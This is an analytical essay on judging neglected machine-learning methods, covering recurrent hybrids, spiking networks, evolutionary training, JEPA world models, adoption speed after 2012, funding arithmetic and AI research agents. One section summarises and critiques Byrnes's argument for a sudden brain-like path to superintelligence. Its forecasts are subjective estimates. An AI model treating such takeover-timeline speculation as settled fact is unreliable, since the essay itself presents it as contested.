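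In 2004 an assessor could have answered most of these questions for convolutional networks. Few people were using them for photographs, and NORB was one of the largest tests on objects. Nobody had compared the networks' learning curves with those of designed features. Fast hardware and labelled photographs were missing, and CPUs were poorly suited to the networks. If the networks had lost to designed features on NORB, that would have counted against them. The answers would have justified a small further test, but not a forecast of success by 2012.

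### Recurrent models, question by question

Recurrent and state-space models are alternatives to the transformer for processing text. A transformer's attention can look back at every earlier token, so the model must store something about each one. A recurrent model keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each new token. In its simplest form, the update is:

```
new state = a × old state + b × input
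```

A simple recurrent model calculates each new state as a times the previous state plus b times the current input. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, inputs of 4, 0 and 0 give states of 4, 2 and 1, so the first input's contribution halves at each step. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, calculate a and b from the current token. If a token doesn't matter, the model can set a near 1 and b near 0, which leaves the 4 almost intact. The LSTM also learns what to keep, but it has to finish each step before starting the next. Mamba's simpler update lets a chip calculate many steps together.

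Recurrent layers are no longer neglected. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models, released in 2026, three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. Large models with no attention layers are still rare.

*What is the largest scale tried?* Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest runs needed 6 × 8×10^9 × 3.5×10^12, or about 1.7×10^23 operations. That is 1,700 times the largest compute budget in the ArchSpace curve fits.

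*How does error fall with scale?* The old LSTM scaled worse than the transformer in Gundlach's experiments, but a redesigned version, the xLSTM, seems to have removed this disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck et al., 2025) compared the xLSTM with transformers at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it had lower loss for the same compute. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, so the result needs independent confirmation.

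Comparing models by loss also misses a weakness in those without attention. When the Nvidia group gave its models a phone book and asked for one person's number, the models without attention did worse than transformers, as they did at other tasks that require copying from earlier text. These models store what they have read in a state of fixed size, which can't hold an unlimited list of numbers exactly.

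*Which complement is missing?* A model without attention lacks exact recall, which a few attention layers can supply. In the Nvidia study, a hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. This complement was therefore available by 2024, although it came from the rival method.

Replacing most attention layers with layers that keep a small, fixed-size state suits current chips, especially for long texts. A transformer with 32 attention layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for every token needs 131,072 bytes per token, or 16.8 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. If only one layer in four uses attention, the figure drops to 4.2 gigabytes, plus the small fixed-size state. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports the same saving of up to 75% for a hybrid of this kind, which generated text up to six times as fast at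 a million tokens.

*What would count against it?* The hybrid's results might get worse relative to the transformer's as both models grow, and there is already some evidence of this. The Chinese company MiniMax built a hybrid with 456 billion parameters in 2025, then returned to full attention for its next model, M2. It said that hybrids had looked as good on standard benchmarks but had done worse at larger scale on problems that need several steps of reasoning. If other developers find the same with equal tuning, the case for hybrids will be much weaker.

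Recurrent layers are no longer overlooked, so it is too late for an investor to back them for that reason. Models that use recurrent layers without any attention layers are still neglected, but they have a known fault that more compute doesn't obviously fix.

### Spiking networks on brain-inspired chips

A spiking unit adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and an input of 0.4 arrives at every step, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2, so the unit fires at the third step and starts again. A suitable chip can do almost nothing between pulses, which should save energy.

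The pulse makes training harder because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. LeCun told Mitchell that researchers in the 1960s were already looking for a way to train networks with several layers, but their binary units ruled out gradient descent. People who train spiking networks today often replace the threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate gradients.

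Spiking networks have been an alternative to standard neural networks since the 1990s. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) say they have failed to catch on largely because standard hardware handles them badly. Another of their examples suggests that hardware is only part of the explanation. Biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together. Copying this would often mean changing one line of code, and it would run on an ordinary chip, yet it hasn't caught on either. Researchers adopt methods that improve their results, and similarity to the brain hasn't been a strong enough reason on its own.

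The largest tests are hard to interpret. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 brain-inspired chips and room for 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but that count isn't evidence that it does anything better than a GPU. A Chinese group's *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The group converted an existing transformer and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, so ordinary training supplied much of the models' capability.

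About 69% of the signals in SpikingBrain were zero. A chip that skipped them all would do about a third of the work, but its developers used GPUs, which gain little from scattered zeros. The method therefore still needs a chip that can skip those zeros and that other people can program easily.

Earlier attempts at unusual computers are discouraging. Dataflow machines, which carry out each operation as soon as its inputs are ready, had able supporters from the 1960s on. Yazdanbakhsh thinks they failed commercially partly because ordinary chips kept getting faster with less effort and existing software was written for them. Both problems also apply to spiking chips.

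Spiking networks should be judged by how much energy they use per correct answer. A spiking network on a chip designed for it should be compared with an ordinary network compressed for a cheap chip of the same generation. If the ordinary network used less energy, the main reason for backing spiking networks would be gone.

### Evolutionary search in place of gradient descent

Evolutionary search can train a network without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. This also works for spiking networks and other systems that have no useful gradient.

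However, random noise gives a poor estimate of the best direction. If a network has n weights and the program tries N copies, with N much smaller than n, the correlation between its estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/n). For a network the size of AlexNet, with 60 million weights, 30 copies give a correlation of about 0.0007. A correlation of 0.1 would take 600,000 copies. Backpropagation calculates the gradient exactly with about as much computation as running three copies.

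*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used evolution to adjust already trained language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies of the model per step. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, this worked better than standard reinforcement learning, even though the arithmetic above implies that it should be hopeless. A likely reason is that a trained model needs changes in relatively few directions, so its total number of parameters overstates the difficulty.

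Training from scratch is a much harder test. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar and colleagues restricted the noise to a compact form that GPUs handle efficiently, which made training with many copies about a hundred times as fast for billion-parameter models. They also trained a recurrent language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic. They didn't show that evolution could match backpropagation at the scale of a leading language model.

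Evolutionary search suits current hardware well. Each machine can run its own copies of the model and report only their scores, whereas machines that share a backpropagation run have to exchange huge numbers of gradients. So a lack of suitable hardware isn't holding evolutionary search back, and cheaper compute won't necessarily help it catch up, because backpropagation benefits too. Convolutional networks were in a better position in 1998, because faster machines helped their rivals much less.

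Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is weak evidence for evolutionary training, although it also uses evolution, because it relies on language models trained by gradient descent. It uses them to generate changes to a program and keeps the best versions. The strongest evidence against evolutionary training would be a series of from-scratch runs in which the number of copies of the network needed grew in proportion to the number of weights.

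### LeCun's predictive world models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, ideally taking into account what an agent does. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the hidden part of a video instead of its frames. One network summarizes the visible part as a list of numbers, and a second does the same for the hidden part. A third predicts the second list from the first. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

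Training has a useless solution in which both summarising networks produce the same list for every video, so the prediction is always right. Designers prevent this by adding a rule, such as a penalty when the lists vary too little between videos.

World models are not short of money. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia and Samsung. Other companies have attracted large sums as well:

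- Odyssey ML raised €267 million from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, as The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reported in June.
- Emulate, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.
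- Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs (2026), announced in September that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, with Li as AMD's chief scientist.

These companies don't all use LeCun's method, JEPA. Emulate's founders worked on Genie, which generates pictures of a world that a user can move through. If that approach turns out to work better, it will be evidence against LeCun's view that predicting pictures wastes effort. An assessor who counts all of this money as support for JEPA will overestimate its popularity.

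LeCun's last major system before he left Meta was V-JEPA 2, which his group published in 2025. Its main network had about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. The group then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach the system the effects of a robot arm's movements. V-JEPA 2 planned each movement in 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a planner based on a video generator, and succeeded more often at moving objects.

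Its gains from scale were modest. Eleven times as many videos added about one percentage point to average accuracy on six recognition tasks, and roughly tripling the number of parameters added another 1.5 points. Accuracy was already above 84%, which left little room to improve, but we can't tell from these figures whether the method would overtake a well-tuned rival. Later preprints from LeCun's circle, released in late May, supported the training target but showed that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

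V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer and runs well on GPUs, so chips aren't the obstacle. The missing complements are a large supply of recordings that show both an action and its result, and a public test that sceptics accept, as Malik accepted ImageNet. Ordinary video seldom records what caused a movement. AMI may not provide such a test soon. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the company as in a "research and building phase" and unwilling to discuss products.

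LeCun's confidence is no substitute for testing JEPA. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he explained at a conference in July why he considers large language models a dead end. Other researchers have had similar doubts, including Louis Castricato, who felt he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models (Associated Press, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). But LeCun was just as sure in the 2000s that deep networks had to be trained on unlabelled data first. A fair test would give JEPA and a video generator the same compute and recordings, then have both plan for a robot in unfamiliar rooms. If JEPA loses, its supporters should lower their expectations.

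### How fast the field switched after 2012

The audit helps to judge whether a method might succeed, but a forecaster also wants to know how quickly a success would spread. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) describes the ImageNet contest's unusually good records of this spread.

| Year | Teams | Use of deep convolutional networks | Best top-5 error without outside data |
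|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 15 over two years | None among the winners | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | The winner | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | The vast majority of entries | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Almost all teams | 6.7% |

After a 23-year wait, the contest's entrants switched to convolutional networks in about one year. Conditions were ideal for a fast change because the test was public, the winning margin was too wide to dispute, and other groups could buy the same graphics cards. The next contest also gave them a deadline.

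The wider change took longer. Fishman and Hancox-Li date the rise of deep learning, which pushed other methods to the margins of vision and language research, to around 2015. Transformers, introduced for translation in 2017, became competitive at classifying images in 2020. One to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a method takes to spread if it clearly outperforms the alternatives and runs on equipment people already have.

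Machine translation had a similar break. In 2005 Google presented a statistical system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores, and some researchers feared that their own work had become pointless. No academic group with modest hardware won convincingly at translating into English until 2013, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023). Neural translation then abruptly ended the statistical method's growth, even though that method had improved steadily for a decade.

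Translation also shows how often promising results from small systems fail to carry over to large ones. Researchers regularly improved small statistical systems by adding knowledge of grammar, and Google tested such ideas at full scale. Saphra and colleagues report that Google's statistical system still worked by looking up phrases when it was retired, and that none of the work on grammar or meaning had produced a lasting invention.

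### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeover

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, expects a much faster change than any of these. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different method, closer to how the brain learns, to reach it first.

He argues from the human brain that a fairly simple and very powerful algorithm must exist, even though nobody has worked it out. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with much the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, which uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout.

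He then makes three guesses about what would happen once someone did:

- A single gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022.
- Between the point where the method first looked relevant and superintelligence, researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of work.
- This would take no more than about two years and might happen within one training run.

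The second guess is the most important. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it could do something that language models couldn't, researchers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it.

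If Byrnes is right, the six questions would give little warning. The method would have few papers, little funding and no large experiments, and its learning curve would look poor until almost the end. He thinks human-level AI of this kind is probably 5 to 25 years away.

Some of the history supports him. AlexNet came from a tiny team, and a month before the contest most vision researchers would have called its method irrelevant. But convolutional networks had already been succeeding for years at tasks such as reading cheques and recognising Chinese characters. AlexNet surprised the vision researchers because they hadn't followed that work, even though it was visible.

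### The case for a slower change

Critics of Byrnes reply that a simple idea can still need years of engineering. The core of a modern language model would fit into a short guide, but it took many researchers years to reach today's performance. Similarly, the basic design of convolutional networks was complete in 1989, but Karpathy's rerun showed how much they could still gain from techniques that mostly came later.

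The ImageNet contest gives a rough idea of the amount of work involved. If each team in 2013 and 2014 put in one and a half person-years, the 60 entries took 90 person-years to bring the error down from 16.4% to 6.7%. The figure per team is only an assumption, and much of the work was duplicated. Even so, the total is three times Byrnes's upper limit, and it covers only one task, on which the method was already winning.

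A second objection is that someone with a large cluster should get striking results from a new method well before anyone can on a gaming card, because the first version is usually inefficient. If the first version needed a thousand times as much compute as the final one, a large company could still run it, but a hobbyist could not. Developers could also combine an early version with a language model, and the method would become useful gradually. Recurrent layers spread through hybrids like this.

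Byrnes argues that progress will be gradual only if some ingredient improves slowly and limits performance at every stage, and he can't think of one. Critics suggest that efficiency is such an ingredient, since finding a thousandfold saving takes many experiments. The improvements that Gundlach's group studied produced a saving of about that size, but this took more than a decade and happened mostly because models were getting larger.

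He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. One of his examples of a hard problem that might have a simple answer was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

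The proof partly supports Byrnes, because the first solution was far longer than it needed to be. But it counts against his claim that language models will help find the next method only as ordinary research tools do, like a search engine or a programming library. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might contribute much more. If so, the next method could arrive sooner than he expects, and companies with the most compute would be more likely to find it than an obscure group.

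The evidence favours the slower view for all four candidates, because each has already had a large public test and none has shown a sudden jump. This evidence can't rule out Byrnes's scenario for a method nobody has discovered.

### Where the 1990s are a poor guide

Testing a new method is far cheaper than it was. A data-centre GPU that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second would finish the smallest ArchSpace test in 97 hours, about a fifth of the time LeNet-5 took to train in 1995. At $3 an hour, the test would cost about $290. Cost is therefore now a poor excuse for neglecting any method that runs on GPUs, though it was a good one for neglecting convolutional networks in 1998.

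News of results also travels faster. As a student in France around 1980, LeCun spent his free Wednesday afternoons searching a library for work on neural networks, and the only recent papers he found were obscure Japanese ones. He didn't meet Hinton until 1985. A researcher today can read a preprint on the day it appears, run the code the same week and ask a language model to adapt it to another task. A neglected method is therefore more likely to be one that many people have looked at and decided not to pursue, which makes neglect a slightly worse sign than it was in 1995. But companies can still keep results secret, and AMI's may not become public until it has something to sell.

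The established method is also much harder to beat now than it was in 1998. A convolutional network then had to outperform a classifier working on hand-made features, while a new method today has to outperform language models that already write software and prove theorems. Byrnes himself expects the next method to have trouble attracting attention and money until it can do something language models can't. Researchers working on the established method can also adopt a rival's best idea, so a method can succeed without its original backers gaining much.

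Finally, companies now design chips for the models they already run, whereas GPUs suited neural networks by accident. Yazdanbakhsh reports that Google's first chip for neural networks did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as the alternatives. A method that can't use such chips starts with a disadvantage of roughly that size. But models change every few months and chips take years to design, so a chip made for today's transformers may also suit the next generation poorly.

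### Dates and odds for the four candidates

The date for judging a neglected method depends on which complement it lacks. Hooker puts a new generation of chips at two to three years, so if spiking networks need two more generations, they won't have suitable hardware before 2030 to 2032. Evolutionary search has no such date, because the compute that would help it also helps its rival. If AMI spends $300 million a year, its $1.03 billion will last until about the middle of 2029, and investors will want a convincing result before then.

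The chances below are subjective estimates. They start from the low success rate of neglected methods and allow for the results each candidate has already produced.

| Candidate | Still neglected in 2026? | Event by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent models | Only without attention | A model with no attention leads on general language tasks | 5% |
| Spiking networks | Yes, outside specialist laboratories | They run a widely used language model at lower energy cost than ordinary networks | 3% |
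| Evolutionary search | Yes, for training from scratch | It replaces backpropagation for training leading models from scratch | 1% |
| Predictive world models | Not by money | JEPA or a close descendant becomes the usual way for robots to plan | 15% |

World models get the highest figure because they run well on existing chips, have funding for a large test and aim at a task that language models haven't solved. If one of the four methods wins a public test by a wide margin and runs on GPUs, most researchers in its area could switch to it within a year. Switching to spiking networks would take longer because each laboratory would first have to buy new chips and learn to program them.

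## Deciding how much to spend on an unproven method

All four of these methods will probably miss their 2030 targets, but a test of one may still be worth funding. The decision also depends on what success would be worth, how much it costs to find out more, and whether the funder would really stop after a bad result.

### Testing before committing

Suppose a method has a 5% chance of success, success is worth 1,000, and a full research programme costs 100. Funding the programme straight away has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000 − 100 = −50.

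Now suppose a test costs 2 per method and passes 80% of the methods that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The funder pays for a programme only if the method passes. Testing 100 such methods costs 200. As in the earlier base-rate example, four successes and 19 failures pass, so the funder pays 2,300 for 23 programmes. The four successes bring in 4,000. Subtracting the cost of the tests and programmes leaves 1,500, or +15 for each method tested.

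In general, the value of the staged plan is:

```
value = p × s × V − [p × s + (1 − p) × f] × C − t
```

Here p is the chance of success, s and f are the shares of successes and failures that pass, V is the value of success, C is the cost of the programme and t is the cost of the test. The figures are invented, so it matters how easily the answer changes:

| Change to the example | Value of the staged plan |
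|---|---|
| None | +15 |
| Chance of success is 1% | −14.6 |
| Chance of success is 20% | +126 |
| Test passes 44% of failures | −7.8 |
| Success is worth 500 | −5 |
| Programme costs 200 | −8 |
| Test costs 20 | −3 |

With the other figures fixed, the plan breaks even at a 3% chance of success. If the chance is above 30%, the funder should skip the test, because losing a fifth of the successes costs more than the test saves. The 44% row is a realistic worry because a pass rate measured on only a few failed methods is uncertain.

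A long wait can also turn the staged plan's gain into a loss. At 5% interest, 1,000 received in 23 years is worth 326 today, and the plan loses 12. If the same payoff arrives after seven years, about as long as cheque reading took, the plan makes a small gain. So a funder in 1989 could reasonably have backed convolutional networks for reading documents but not for recognising photographs.

The payoff should include only what the money changes. If success is worth 50 a year and another group would have succeeded two years later anyway, the funder gains 100 instead of 1,000, and the plan loses 21.

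The test is worth paying for only if the funder stops when the method fails it. A funder who continues whatever the result ends up at −52, worse off than without the test. Stopping is hard, partly because in the example the test rejects one of the five methods that would have succeeded.

A test is easier to act on if the method's supporters say beforehand what they expect. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) recommends deriving a specific, visible pattern from an idea and building a small experiment to detect it, including a case where the pattern should weaken. In 2004, supporters of convolutional networks could have predicted that moving the toys in the NORB photographs would barely hurt the network, because shared filters should cope well with changes of position. The network's error did rise only slightly.

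### How a well-informed field can drop a good method

A funder who ran the staged plan on 20 independent methods would make an average profit of 300, but would have a 44% chance of no successes. This risk is one reason to keep several lines of research going, and the funder would need to be able to survive a run of failures.

No single funder divides a research field's money among competing methods. Researchers mostly work on whatever looks best to them, and the results they share can lead all of them to abandon a good method. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who put it above 50% try the new treatment.

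The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each multiplies a researcher's odds that it is better by 40/60. After both results, the most hopeful researcher drops from 66% to 46%, and the others are lower still. All four return to the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. When the new treatment is better, two such results occur together 16% of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about the other trial, she would have dropped only to about 56% and tried again.

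Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one arrangement the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in another they all saw everyone's results. The circle settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. A comparison of all possible networks of three to six people showed the same trade-off. With few links, an unlucky run of results reaches only a few researchers, so someone keeps testing the new treatment, but good results also spread slowly.

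The circle's advantage over the fully connected group depended on the problem being very hard, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016). Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Raising the new treatment's rate to 51% shrank the circle's advantage in a group of six to about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage vanished. With 100 researchers and the original rates, the circle was right in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Adding researchers or running larger trials improved accuracy without such a delay.

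In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety helps only with difficult problems and that keeping it delays agreement. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) describe one in which teams of six whose members saw all of each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. They also cite another in which sparse links were a disadvantage.

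Zollman's model fits only part of the history of convolutional networks. In the model, the new method is already better, but researchers don't know it. In 1998 the hardware was far too slow for photographs, so more trials would have given disappointing results. The model fits 2010 better, because researchers then had the hardware and the images but didn't try the method.

Vision researchers and neural network researchers also had little contact with each other. This may have helped the neural network researchers persist, but it also kept their results from reaching vision researchers. Deliberately reducing communication would therefore be a poor way to protect neglected methods.

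### Paying some people to try the less promising option

A single decision-maker facing this problem can mostly use the option that looks best and occasionally try another. Individual researchers have less reason to try alternatives, because they bear the loss from a failed attempt while everyone benefits from a success. The economic model in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) suggests that good communication makes this worse, because people who can easily watch others experiment do less experimenting themselves.

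Funders can make up for this without restricting access to results. Wu and O'Connor suggest giving most of the money to the most promising approach and small amounts to less promising ones. Funders could give long-term grants to laboratories whose equipment or training ties them to an unpopular approach. When reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, funders could choose among the acceptable ones by lottery, with better odds for the favourites. Wu and O'Connor also think researchers who take on unpromising work deserve some compensation, since they are less likely to make a discovery that advances their careers.

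These measures have limits. Businesses fund 72% of American research and development, according to Wu and O'Connor, so public agencies can steer only a minority of it. Small grants also don't remove the advantages a dominant method has built up. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that each year of work on neural networks adds software and skills that make the next year's work on them cheaper, while the alternatives get no such help. They think we can find out whether an alternative is better only by investing as much in it.

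That standard is too demanding for a first decision, because a small scaling test can often rule out a weak candidate for a few hundred dollars. But their argument is a good reason not to treat a close loss as final when the new method has had ten weeks of tuning and the established one has had ten years.

### Ideas whose value shows only later

Even a funded method can disappear if the people using it can't publish. Lotfi and colleagues argue in an ICML position paper that judging research mainly by benchmark scores removes ideas whose value lies in a use nobody has thought of yet. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became decisive for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear.

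Lotfi and colleagues find the same pattern in AI. The mathematics behind backpropagation appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. U-Net, a network designed to outline structures in medical images, later became the core of programs that generate pictures. Nobody could have judged either idea at the time by its eventual use. They also cite the move to support vector machines, which they call reasonable at the time but misleading in the end.

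Another of their examples helps their case less. The conference accepted the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, even though the paper did not claim to beat existing methods and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough.

Their proposals would change how the field chooses papers and projects:

- Conferences would rank submissions under several sets of criteria and accept the best from each, so that a new approach could get in without a benchmark gain.
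- Organisers would choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.
- Editors would treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an interesting idea.
- Exploratory work would have its own venues and long-term funding, with a time limit and a later check on what it produced.
- Reviewers would give credit for showing that a common assumption is wrong, even if the paper offers no replacement.

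One objection is that competition on benchmarks, with most people working on one family of methods, has been extremely productive. Lotfi and colleagues themselves list AlphaFold, GPT-4 and image generators among this competition's results. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who are generally critical of such concentration, acknowledge that a shared design lets researchers read papers from other fields and borrow their techniques. ImageNet entrants also made rapid progress once nearly all of them used convolutional networks.

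Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks can only help choose among ideas that somebody has kept working on. They add that past progress on measurable tasks is weak evidence about questions such as whether a system is safe, where people don't agree on what success means.

Their reply is right about convolutional networks, which survived because a few people kept working on them when they were unpopular. But a larger benchmark also ended the neglect, so the history supports building better benchmarks at least as strongly as it supports relying on them less.

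They also say that if they are wrong, the only harm would be "some inefficiency". In the invented example, giving 20 untested methods full programmes would cost 2,000 and bring in 1,000 on average. Whether protection is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the time limits and later checks, which their paper mentions only briefly.

### What each explanation says to buy

If compute is the limit, a big programme started early pays for results that existing machines can't produce, so it makes more sense to keep a small group working on the method until the hardware improves. If the hardware will arrive in ten years and the staged plan will then be worth 15, the plan is worth about 9.2 today at 5% interest, enough to support a group costing 1.2 a year until then. This assumes the method would be lost without the group. A sensible annual budget for the group is therefore about a hundredth of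 the full programme's. The small Canadian programme that Hinton led from 2004 was roughly like this.

The group should repeat the same small experiment as machines improve. If the gap between the method and the leading alternative narrows each time, more compute is probably helping, and the funder can estimate when the method will be worth testing on a larger scale.

If institutions are holding the method back, waiting achieves nothing, and the money should go into software, datasets and fair comparisons now. Spending that helps only one method is still worth only a modest amount. If success is worth 50 a year, bringing it forward by three years is worth 150, and the 5% chance of success reduces the expected value to 7.5. A dataset or a fair comparison can be worth more because it is useful whichever method wins.

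| What is scarce | What to pay for | What to put off | When this applied to convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A small group and a repeated small experiment | A full programme | Until about 2007 |
| Labelled data | A shared dataset large enough to compare learning curves | More tuning on small datasets | About 2007 to 2009 |
| Attention | A fair comparison, and a team to enter the field's main contest | Waiting for faster machines | 2010 to 2012 |

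A funder rarely knows which row applies, and spending too early can be a worse mistake than waiting too long. Funding a full programme on photographs in 1998 would probably have lost nearly all of the money, while waiting too long in 2010 would have delayed the result by at most two years. If a method will probably fail, the small group and the shared dataset are therefore better choices than the full programme until the hardware is clearly good enough.

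### Using AI agents to retest old methods

AI agents that design and run experiments could make the first test much cheaper. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models do this on eight new, open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the programs for every model, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU, which would cost $120 at $3 an hour.

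Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing for experiments to match the best attempt on each problem by one of 24 human experts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. Leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so agents' efficiency at reaching an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to go beyond it.

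These problems resemble retesting a neglected method, because a person chose the question and the agent had to find out what worked. Someone would still have to choose an old paper, but an agent could then tune its method with current techniques and compare it with a competing method that had received the same effort.

Agents appear to be weaker at that choice:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches.
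- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies in political economy better than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

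The first two results are weaker evidence about neglected methods than they seem. In both, a model scores well by agreeing with human researchers, so a proposal to revive an unpopular method would score badly even if it was right. In 2005, for example, a model that perfectly predicted vision researchers' choices would have recommended support vector machines rather than convolutional networks.

Cutting the test's cost from 2 to a thirtieth of that raises the value of the staged plan only from 15 to 16.9, because most of the money goes on full programmes for the 19 methods that pass the test but then fail. The funder therefore gains more from adding another test than from making the existing one cheaper.

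| Chance of success | One test at 2 | Two independent tests at 2 each | Two independent tests at a thirtieth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +15 | +22.5 | +24.9 |
| 1% | −14.6 | −0.6 | +1.7 |

In this example, the funder pays for the second test only if the method passes the first. With two cheap tests, even a method with a 1% chance of success becomes barely worth examining. Funders could then examine many more old methods, including ones with no famous advocate.

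But the second test adds this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two runs by the same agent could share a programming error or give up on the same unfamiliar technique. It would be safer to use a different model and different data, and to have someone who knows the old method check the agent's implementation.

Forty GPU hours also cover only small experiments. Even the smallest ArchSpace test needs more than twice as much computing. A method that overtakes its rival only at large scale could fail every small experiment. Agents will help least with methods that need new hardware, because running a spiking network on a GPU doesn't show how much energy it would use on a suitable chip.
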